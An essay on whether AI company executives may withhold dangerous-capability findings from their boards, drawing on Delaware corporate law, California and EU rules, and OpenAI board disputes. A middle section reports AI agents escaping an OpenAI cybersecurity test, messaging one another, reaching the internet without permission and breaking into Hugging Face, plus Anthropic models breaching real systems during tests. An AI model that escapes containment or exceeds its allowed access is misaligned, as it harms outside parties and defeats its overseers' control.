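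The law's wording, in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, is a little broader than that. It requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" at least once a quarter, and does not mention summaries. The only exception is that the company does not have to share the report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. If an employee accused the chief executive of hiding a finding, the company would still have to share the report with the other directors.

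There is no exception for dangerous information, though the legislature did consider that problem elsewhere in the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact the documents they publish as necessary to protect public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redaction where they can and keep the full version for five years. A company could not easily claim the same power over what it sends to its own directors, but it could argue that it need not attach the testers' raw data to an employee's report.

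SB 53 has significant gaps as a way of informing the board:

- An employee has to make a report. If all eight people who know about the pathogen trust the chief executive to handle it, nothing reaches the directors. With so few people in the secret, "anonymous" may not mean much either.
- The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that is already available elsewhere in much the same form.
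- The danger has to come from a model above the computing threshold, so a smaller model with the same ability would fall outside the definition.
- A company could release a model between one quarterly report and the next.

The same companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the results, when or before they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Neither rule requires the company to tell its board. If management handled these documents without involving the directors, a state official could learn about a danger before the board did.

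### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead gives a body at the top of the company responsibility for the risk. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models.

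In that chapter, companies promise to define who at each level of the organization is responsible for "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. One of those levels is "the management body in its supervisory function", which at a Delaware corporation would mean the board. A company meets the oversight standard by assigning this responsibility to a specific committee of that body, such as a risk or audit committee. Small and medium-sized companies may assign it to a single member instead. The management body must also oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have the resources they need, including access to information.

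A member of such a committee could reasonably cite this when asking why management had not passed on a dangerous finding. But the code allows a company to give the oversight role to "another suitable independent body", such as a council, so the information might lawfully go to people who are not directors. The code also does not require management to send every finding to the committee, and it sets no deadline for sending them.

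Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the AI Act's own duties for these models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing the duties in August 2026, and it can fine developers that break them. The code does not give individual directors a right to sue for information, so a director who wanted to see a particular finding would still have to rely on Delaware law.

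## What AI company boards have and have not been told

Most of what outsiders know about how AI companies inform their directors concerns OpenAI. It came out because the board fired the chief executive in 2023, Elon Musk sued the company, and another company announced in July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. Former OpenAI directors have accused management of leaving things out and giving them false information. No one has reported that management told them a finding was too dangerous for the board to hear.

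### The ChatGPT launch and the firing of Sam Altman

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was a director of the nonprofit that controlled the company. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Toner said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied.

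ChatGPT was not a dangerous-capability finding. OpenAI already sold access to similar models and called the launch a research preview, so an executive could honestly have thought it too minor to raise with the board. Toner also said that Altman often gave directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. This complaint is more relevant here because directors who are wrong about how a company tests its models cannot tell which test results they are missing.

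Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were also directors, so part of the board knew about the launch. Toner's complaint is, in effect, that management did not tell the outside directors, who had no reason to ask about a product they had not heard of.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman. In a statement published that day, the directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to remove him, lost their board seats.

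A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the firing, and that the November statement accurately gave the board's reasons. 9to5Mac (2024) reported that the firm also found the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the firm had concluded the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

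Taylor replied to Toner's podcast interview that OpenAI was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He and Larry Summers, another new director, later wrote in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman. They also said they had found him forthcoming.

The review contradicts Toner less than that reply suggests. Directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them about safety without evidence that any particular product is unsafe. But the finding about the November statement shows only that the directors gave their real reasons, and they could still have been mistaken about Altman. Toner and McCauley did not accept the new board's conclusion that Altman should stay. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable",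 according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and several former directors testified about what the board had known.

In a video deposition, Toner repeated that she had learned about ChatGPT from social media, the Daily Journal reported. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, quoted her as saying this made her believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

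McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI's unusual structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to the Piedmont Exedra. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she also said Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT and that directors worried about conflicts of interest he had not disclosed. Shivon Zilis, a third former director, gave the same account of the launch, California Insider reported.

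None of the three is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman, and Zilis is Musk's companion. Still, the outside directors probably had no notice of the launch, because all three agree on this and OpenAI could have disproved it by producing a single email notifying the board.

It is harder to judge whether Altman meant to mislead them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). When Musk's lawyer told Altman that people he had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). None of this testimony describes Altman refusing to answer a director because the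 answer would be dangerous.

### The 2023 breach and Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI's management reportedly told the board about at least one security breach that it kept from the public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but not the public or the FBI.

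According to the Times, the executives thought the public did not need to know about the hack because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They did not give danger as a reason for keeping quiet. The story took more than a year to reach the press, even though the staff and the directors had heard about it.

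Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. He said that OpenAI's leaders were angry that he had gone to the board, that the company gave him a formal warning for it, and that it cited the memo as a major reason when it fired him in 2024.

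OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and said it had told the board about the 2023 breach before he joined. The incident that prompted him to contact the directors may therefore have been a different one, since he says it happened after he wrote the memo as an employee.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, management did not want staff to take security concerns directly to directors. Discouraging direct reports could leave a board almost as uninformed as refusing to give it information, because directors would hear only what the chief executive chose to pass on. But it differs from claiming that directors cannot safely know something. The directors received the memo, and Aschenbrenner said they used it to press management about security.

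OpenAI had another dispute about confidentiality in the fall of 2026, when it fired three members of its safety staff. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that was investigating OpenAI's agents. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR and said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

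That dispute was about what employees may tell an outside evaluator, not what management may keep from directors. It could still affect the board indirectly if it made other employees less willing to report problems. The three wrote in a joint letter that staff were now "afraid to speak."

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for material that would help them solve the test. The break-in was direct evidence that OpenAI's models could carry out a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had therefore made a dangerous-capability finding, largely by accident.

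OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that makes it possible to trace who at the company knew what:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | Who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents were leaving one another messages and had reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| June 27 | Agents in a cybersecurity test were probing the research network | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
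| July 5 | Someone had gained administrator-level control of a software server that the agents used | Incident responders |
| July 19 | Agents were behaving unexpectedly inside OpenAI's own systems | Security staff, who began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face | Incident responders |

After the July 5 discovery, OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, so they could hardly have explained it to the directors. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

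It is unclear when any director first heard about the problem. OpenAI said in a public statement on July 21 that it was "regularly briefing" its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, on the new security controls and their effects. At least some directors therefore seem to have known by then, although they cannot have received many briefings, because OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack only the day before. On July 24, a spokesperson said the committee was also overseeing the company's review of the incident (Fortune, 2026).

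The July statement does not give the date of the first briefing or indicate whether the committee had heard about the signals in May and June. According to the technical report, teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and the report's timeline of key events includes no briefing for directors. The committee members may have told the rest of the board immediately, but OpenAI's description of the committee's role does not show whether they did.

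The committee may have had no routine way to learn of the danger earlier. OpenAI reorganized it in September 2024 and gave it authority to delay model launches over safety concerns, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Management was supposed to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so briefings tied to releases could easily have missed it.

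OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate and who can stop a test. Its description of those rules does not specify how serious an incident must be before someone tells the directors. A board that wanted to avoid a repeat could set that threshold itself.

Some executives may have had more warning than the technical report suggests. On September 29, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). That passage does not mention the board. If the Times report is accurate, the executives did not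 act because of the release schedule, and they had an ordinary commercial motive not to tell the directors about the warning.

Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing in response. Under Delaware law, its liability would depend partly on what the directors knew and when, and outsiders cannot currently establish either.

OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the whole episode was too dangerous to describe to directors, because within about five weeks of discovering the attack it published a 38-page account of how the agents carried it out. It could have had a better reason to restrict the technical details in July, while software makers were still fixing the flaws, but nothing it has published suggests that it withheld those details from the committee for that reason.

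### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

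OpenAI gives a slightly different account. It says its security team noticed unusual activity on OpenAI's systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, after the two companies compared evidence. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so management could not have told the directors about it then.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It is unclear which number the directors had heard. A company may tell its board much more than it tells the public, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI misled its directors, but it does make OpenAI's public statements a poor guide to how many incidents the board should have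 asked about.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is suing for public nuisance and for unfair or deceptive business practices. Neither claim depends directly on when the directors found out, though the state could obtain board papers as evidence if the case continues.

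### Anthropic's break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

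It is unclear when Anthropic's directors learned of these incidents. They could have read about the first of them in the company's announcement by July 30, but a director would want to know before the public does, especially if the board had to decide whether to suspend testing. Anthropic's public disclosure does not show whether it told the board first.

### Why the absence of a known hazard claim proves little

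These disputes were about omission, delay and honesty. That could mean that executives at AI companies have never tried to withhold a finding from their boards on the ground that it was too dangerous, or that they have tried and nobody outside the company found out.

Board minutes are normally private, and directors have a duty to keep the company's confidential information secret. If a chief executive told directors that a finding was too dangerous to share with them and they accepted this, no firing or lawsuit would bring it to light. If management hid the finding's existence, even the directors would not know there was anything to dispute. The public learned about OpenAI's problems from people who had fallen out with the company and from an attack that its victim had already announced. Neither kind of source is likely to reveal a secret that management and the board agreed to keep.

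## Does the danger of a finding let management keep it from the board?

At its strongest, the hazard claim of the invented company's chief executive has four steps:

1. The details of the finding would cause serious harm if they leaked.
2. Each additional person who receives them makes a leak more likely.
3. The directors can do their job without them.
4. Management may therefore decide, without asking the board, that the directors will not get them.

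Management could be right about all of the first three claims, which are mostly about facts. The last claim is about authority and does not follow from them, just as being right that a merger is a bad idea does not give an accountant the power to veto it.

A lot also depends on what "the details" means. Management has a good case on the facts for withholding the model's answers about the pathogen, but a poor one for withholding everything beyond the words "a serious finding".

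### Would a leak cause serious harm?

The danger probably does let management keep the model's answers from the board. The testers found that the answers give usable help, and nobody can make a laboratory method secret again once it is online. A company does not have to prove that an attack is likely before it restricts access to the instructions, even though an attacker would still need materials, equipment and some skill.

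Danger is a much weaker reason to withhold a finding's existence, its severity and the general evidence for it, because AI companies already publish information of this kind. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. It reported that the model had "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge" and that individuals or small groups with limited resources might misuse it. It also listed the safeguards against such misuse and rated the overall risk of help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic redacted one appendix. A chief executive who told the directors less than this would have to argue that the kind of information another company has published is too dangerous to share with seven people who have a legal duty of confidentiality.

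Management can fairly reply that Anthropic was reporting low risks, and that news that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a particular pathogen would be more useful to an attacker. That is a good reason to tell directors aloud in a closed room instead of by email, and perhaps to leave out the pathogen's name at first, but not to hide from them that the danger is biological and that the testers think it is grave.

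If management wants to release the model, it is proposing to give the public a system that can produce these answers, with safeguards as the main barrier. It would be odd to accept that risk but find it intolerable to tell seven directors. An executive could answer that the safeguards are more reliable than people, but the board needs to know how reliable the safeguards are before it approves the release.

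The harm may also fade with time. Attack code that exploits a software flaw becomes much less useful once users have installed a fix, so a good reason for secrecy may no longer hold two months later. A method for making a pathogen does not become less useful in this way.

### How much risk does each reader add?

Suppose each person who has the test results has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. (The figure is invented, and there seems to be no good public evidence on how often directors leak safety findings.) The chance that at least one of the eight employees leaks them is then 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%. Telling two directors would raise the risk to about 9.6%, with ten people informed, and telling all seven would raise it to about 14%, with fifteen informed.

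On these figures, informing the whole board nearly doubles the risk. If the leaked material were a method for killing large numbers of people, that increase would be serious, and a good reason not to give the model's answers to every director.

However, leaks are unlikely to be independent. The eight employees probably read the results on the same internal system, and a hacker who broke into it would get everything whether it had eight authorized readers or fifteen. If a break-in is the main danger, adding directors to that system changes little. But if the directors read the results on a separate board website with weaker security, hackers gain a new way in. Most of the added risk would come from the first director to use the website, and the other six would add little.

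The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak. If each director had only a 0.1% chance of leaking, telling all seven would raise the total risk of a leak from 7.7% to about 8.4%. At 3% each, it would rise to about 25%. Management is unlikely to know which figure is closer to the truth, and it is not a neutral judge of the directors who supervise it.

Companies have already let outsiders work with dangerous material when they thought it useful. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic tested how much Claude could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants, contracted through two other companies, had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte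 graded the plans. An executive could reasonably say that the test needed those people and does not need the directors, but then the case for secrecy depends mainly on what directors need to know, and much less on how many of them there are.

Keeping the board ignorant can also raise the risk of an attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one leak in twenty would lead to an attack. Telling all seven directors would then add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an attack. Suppose also that releasing the model with its present safeguards carries a 10% chance of an attack, and that uninformed directors are five percentage points more likely to approve the release. Not telling them then adds 0.5 points, which is more than telling them would add, so secrecy makes the public slightly less safe.

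Different guesses would reverse the result. But an executive who considers only the risk of leaks will always conclude that fewer readers are better, and that reasoning would justify telling the board nothing about anything dangerous.

### What directors need in order to decide

Directors need to know that a finding exists before they can make any decision about it. How much more they need depends on the decision:

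| Decision | Severity | Evidence | Harmful details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model | A full account, including whether the safeguards work | The testers' methods, success rates, confidence and disagreements | Rarely |
| Approve a budget for security or testing | Enough to judge how much to spend | A short summary | No |
| Pause work on the model | Enough to compare the danger with the cost of waiting | Whatever is available, even if preliminary | No |

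A release requires the most information because it is hard to undo, especially if people can download the model. A pause requires less because the board can lift it a week later.

Management is therefore right that directors usually don't need the harmful details. Most directors could not tell a working laboratory method from a useless one anyway. The main exception is when the testers disagree about whether the model's answers would work. In that case the answers are the evidence, and someone the board trusts, such as a director with the right training or an outside microbiologist, may have to read them.

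The argument fails if management extends it to the severity of a finding and the evidence for it, because directors would then have to accept a conclusion they could not test. For example, a section of Anthropic's February report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR additional non-public material, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. This does not mean the risk was high, but a director who had seen only the words "very low" would not have known that a well-informed reader found the support for the claim inadequate.

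A summary can also hide disagreement inside the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a decision at Anthropic to raise a risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A board that receives only the final rating cannot tell whether the decision was unanimous or close.

In its rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic seems to recognize the problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 requires the board to approve a risk report if the decision to continue relies partly on Anthropic's models adding little to the danger from other companies' models. If the company heavily redacts a report on a very capable model, an independent third party must review it. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has sections on redactions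 and external review.

### Relying on a summary that leaves things out

Directors who accept a summary may worry that they will be liable if it is wrong. Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees and board committees report. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Good faith is the most important and trickiest of these conditions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

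The best-known cautionary example of a board relying on too little information is that of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. In September 1980 its chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, asked the board to sell the company for $55 a share. He spoke for 20 minutes about an agreement he had never read, and the directors had no documents about the deal. The chief financial officer said $55 was within a fair range, but he had studied only whether a buyer could finance the purchase with borrowed money, and no director asked to see his work. The board approved the sale after two hours.

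In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. It said that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Because the decision was rushed and little was in writing, the directors had a duty to ask questions. The court did not require them to hire an outside expert, and it accepted that a company's own managers are often the best source of information.

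The same court was more forgiving when Disney's directors overlooked a cost. They had relied on a pay expert, Graef Crystal, when they approved a contract for the company's president, Michael Ovitz. Ovitz left after little more than a year with an enormous payout, and Crystal said he should have calculated the possible cost beforehand. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the court held that Crystal's hindsight did not remove the directors' protection. But it said directors could lose that protection if, for example, they failed to consider important, available information and the omission was so obvious as to be grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised.

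Directors are safest when they have no reason to suspect a problem. In *The Cirillo Family Trust v. Moezinia*, the Court of Chancery protected directors who had relied on outside lawyers to prepare a merger notice to stockholders. The lawyers' advice was seriously flawed, but the directors did not know that.

A director who reads a summary marked "harmful details omitted" knows that something is missing, what kind of thing it is, and why. If the summary covers the severity, the evidence, the safeguards and any disagreement, the missing method probably does not matter to the decision, and section 141(e) would likely protect a director who relied on the summary. But directors who approved a release after hearing only that management was handling "a serious finding" would be in much the same position as Trans Union's board. They would know they lacked the information most relevant to their vote.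 No Delaware court appears to have decided either case.

Section 141(e) may also not protect a director with a personal stake in the decision. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, found that the Court of Chancery had limited the protection to disinterested directors accused of carelessness. Uebler argued that the statute contains no such limit and that the court should reconsider. Until it does, a director whose own firm would profit from the model's release should not count on section 141(e).

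In any case, the section only protects directors from liability. It does not give officers permission to withhold anything from them.

### Can management decide this alone?

The closest authority is *WeWork*, where Bouchard held that management could not assert privilege against directors on its own initiative, because the board has ultimate responsibility for the corporation. That reasoning applies beyond legal advice, so management should not be able to withhold a finding from the board because it is dangerous. Danger is a weaker ground than privilege, since no statute or known decision lets officers refuse directors information because it is hazardous.

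Management's best reply is that danger is a better reason for secrecy than privilege is, because privilege protects the corporation, while secrecy about a dangerous finding protects outsiders. Directors are joint clients of the corporation's lawyers, so showing them a lawyer's letter does not break the confidence. Showing them a method for making a pathogen does increase the danger. Although the board can waive the corporation's privilege, it cannot accept that danger on behalf of outsiders, who never agreed to let it take risks with their lives.

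This is a serious argument, and *WeWork* does not fully resolve it. A judge might well consider a threat to the public a stronger reason to limit a director's access than a lawyer's confidences. But it does not follow that the chief executive should set the limit. The potential victims did not choose the chief executive either. Delaware law gives the board the job of weighing their safety against other concerns, and does so expressly for public benefit corporations. In *WeWork*, management's practical concerns about sharing information had to "give way" to the board's authority.

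The decision leaves management some room. Bouchard ruled out limits that management imposes "untethered" from the board's oversight. An executive who follows a policy the board has adopted is acting under that oversight. An executive who holds back the model's answers for a few days while arranging a secure meeting probably is too. Management can also decide which employees may open a file, since boards routinely delegate such decisions. But a board can take back what it has delegated, so the chief executive cannot cite the delegation as a reason to refuse the board.

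The hardest case is a board that the chief executive honestly believes would misuse the information. Suppose four of the seven directors wanted the method to sell it. The executive would be right to refuse, and a court would be very unlikely to help the directors get it. The executive should also contact the authorities. But the refusal would respond to evidence of wrongdoing by particular people, and it would not justify a general power to decide what honest directors may know.

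### The contrast with classified information

A defense contractor may have classified documents that some of its directors are not allowed to read. An AI company's management could cite this as proof that the law accepts keeping secrets from directors when the stakes are high enough.

But federal law imposes this secrecy. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), a regulation for contractors, rests on statutes and executive orders. Under section 117.7, a federal agency considers the people who can influence the company's management or its classified work. It can require them to qualify for access or allow the company to formally exclude them.

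Even then, the company's governing board, not management, must adopt the exclusion by formal action, document it and send the agency a copy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar rule, under which the "board of directors or similar executive body" affirms the exclusion of directors by name.

The board must also affirm that the excluded person's position does not allow them to adversely affect how the company carries out its classified contracts. A board would struggle to affirm this of a director who was about to vote on that work. The chief executive in the example, by contrast, wants to keep all seven directors from learning about the finding while they remain responsible for the model.

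A company cannot give its own test results classified status just by deciding that they are dangerous. If the results of a joint test with a government agency were lawfully classified, the restriction on sharing them would come from the government, and the directors could ask the agency to confirm it.

### What this means for the invented company

The chief executive has a good reason to leave the model's answers out of the first briefing, but no good reason to tell the directors only that there is "a serious finding". The directors should learn that the finding concerns a pathogen, which model it involves, and whether the company was about to release that model. They should also hear how often the model succeeded, how confident the testers are, whether the safeguards work, and whether anyone on the team disagrees. The chief executive could cover most of this aloud, without slides or handouts.

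The board should then decide whether any director will read the actual answers, and under what restrictions. The chief executive can argue for keeping them secret, ask for time to set up a secure room, or put an objection in the minutes. If the board still wants to see the answers for a proper reason, the chief executive must comply or resign. In practice, the directors may well not want to see them. The dangerous material would then stay with the same eight people, and the board would know enough to supervise them.

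### What a refused board or director can do

If management refuses to share a finding, the board's simplest response is to withhold approval. In *Van Gorkom*, the court criticized the directors for not even considering a break in the meeting to get more information. An AI company's board can likewise postpone a vote on a release, or order management to pause work on the model until the board has a proper briefing.

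The board can also vote to order disclosure, and the directors can meet by telephone or video. Acting without a meeting requires every director's consent in writing or electronically, so a chief executive who sits on the board could block it. The order should identify the records, set a deadline, and go directly to the head of testing, who may be more willing to cooperate after a clear instruction from the board.

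A director who cannot persuade the other directors can sue for the records under section 220(d). A judge would then fairly consider the argument that the finding is too dangerous to share, and could let the director read the report but not the model's answers. The case could take months.

Finally, the board can discipline the chief executive, for example by reducing a bonus, or dismiss and replace them. It should first check the bylaws, which may set the procedure for removing officers and filling vacancies, and the chief executive's employment contract, which may promise severance pay. If the chief executive disputes the dismissal, section 225 of the Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery decide whether it was valid and order the production of records related to that issue.

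Firing the chief executive is a risky way for a board to get information, as Sam Altman's quick return to OpenAI suggests. At the hypothetical company, a new chief executive would also need help from the seven other employees who know about the finding. If they agreed with the former chief executive that the directors should not see it, the board would have to persuade at least one of them to open the file.

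## How a board can lawfully restrict dangerous details among its own members

Once the directors of the invented company know that the finding concerns a pathogen, they have to decide which of them will read the model's actual answers, and they may well want to limit this to two or three people. Security staff use the term "compartmentalization" for restricting information to named people who need it for their work.

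A board that openly restricts dangerous details among its own members is in a much stronger legal position than a chief executive who withholds them alone. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the company, including its secrets. When directors vote on a restriction, even those who lose the vote know what is being withheld and can ask the board to reconsider at its next meeting. Directors cannot object if management withholds the details without their knowledge.

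### The Market Basket committee

A 2026 decision about Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, gives boards more room to restrict information among their members than earlier cases did. By May 2025, three of the chain's directors had lost confidence in its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas. They had heard rumors that his lieutenants were preparing a walkout like the one that nearly bankrupted the company in 2014. They expected another director, Bill Shea, to pass whatever he heard to Demoulas.

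At a telephone board meeting on May 16, the three formed an executive committee of themselves and gave it the board's full powers. Shea objected that it seemed "designed to keep information from him". The committee suspended Demoulas, and the full board ratified its actions on May 30, with Shea abstaining. The three fired Demoulas in September.

Laster (2026), in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, rejected Demoulas's claim in the *Market Basket Answer and Counterclaim* (2025) that the committee was an unlawful "shadow" body the board had created to "box out" Shea. A board can form a committee to exclude a director if it has a rational basis, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, and the three directors rationally believed that Shea would share information to the company's detriment. Laster noted that a long exclusion could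 in theory be unfair enough to challenge, but held that five months was not.

An AI company's board should not rely too heavily on this case. The trial was about whether the directors acted properly in suspending and firing Demoulas, who had to prove that they acted in bad faith. If Shea had sued for records under section 220(d), the company would have had to prove that his purpose was improper. The three directors also distrusted Shea in particular, whereas a board that restricts a pathogen method because every extra reader adds risk would be excluding directors nobody distrusts. That seems rational too, but no Delaware court appears to have considered it.

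Under the same opinion, all directors, including one the board excludes, must have the chance to participate meaningfully in any matter that comes before the board. Some directors may talk and gather information beforehand, but Laster wrote that they must share whatever is material to the board's decision. They also cannot settle the matter privately and make the meeting a formality.

Directors also cannot deceive one another about what a meeting is for. In *Bäcker* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that regular board meetings need no advance agenda. But if a company's charter or bylaws require notice of what a special meeting will consider, a false or misleadingly incomplete notice can allow a court to set aside the decisions made there. A board that calls a special meeting about the pathogen therefore should not label it "product update", but could call it "a safety matter concerning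 an unreleased model", which would be honest and tell an attacker very little.

### Ways to restrict access

The most flexible tool is a committee. Under section 141(c) of the Delaware Code, a board can set up a committee of one or more directors and give it almost all of the board's powers. At companies incorporated since July 1996, a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute requires stockholders to vote on, other than the election or removal of directors. These limits don't cover releasing an AI model, so a board could let a committee of two directors decide whether to release one. Only directors can be members, so a microbiologist from outside the board could advise the committee but not vote.

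Under the default rules, a majority of a committee's members makes a quorum, so a committee of two needs both members present, and both must agree before it can act. The board should specify what happens if they disagree, and the simplest option is to send the question back to the full board. The board can also name an alternate in case one of them is absent.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013), Wachtell Lipton interprets *Kalisman* as requiring an appropriate record when a board forms a committee that excludes a director. Laster said in that case that how much the committee must tell the other directors "is likely fact-dependent". A board can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing a duty to report into the resolution that creates the committee.

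Directors can also agree in advance not to see certain material. Perkins Coie's *Handling Divergent Interests of Directors By the Book* (2022) gives the example of a non-US citizen who joins the board of a company with classified government information. The director agrees never to see that information, and to resign if the company's lawyers advise that directors need it to fulfill their duties.

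The promise to resign makes sense there because the company cannot legally show the director the documents. It would be a bad idea at an AI company because it would remove a director when the board most needed one, on the advice of lawyers who may work closely with management. An AI company can show its own test results to anyone it likes, so its directors could instead agree not to read harmful details unless they need them for a decision. The agreement would bind only the directors who made it, and courts have not settled how far directors can agree to give up access that their duties require.

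If nobody on the board can judge a laboratory method, an expert adviser can read the details and report to the directors. Section 141(e) would normally protect directors who relied on the report. The adviser should not come from the team that tested the model, since part of the job is to check that team's conclusions. An adviser who is not a director has no statutory right to records, so the company can set strict terms by contract, including a ban on keeping notes.

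A director who wants to see the material in person could read it in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection and with a security staff member present. The wording of section 220 gives some support to a ban on copying. It gives stockholders a right to inspect records "and to make copies and extracts", but gives directors a right to "examine" them, and mentions copies for directors only among the things a court may order. A board could argue that reading a document counts as examining it, but a judge might not accept this and could order copies anyway.

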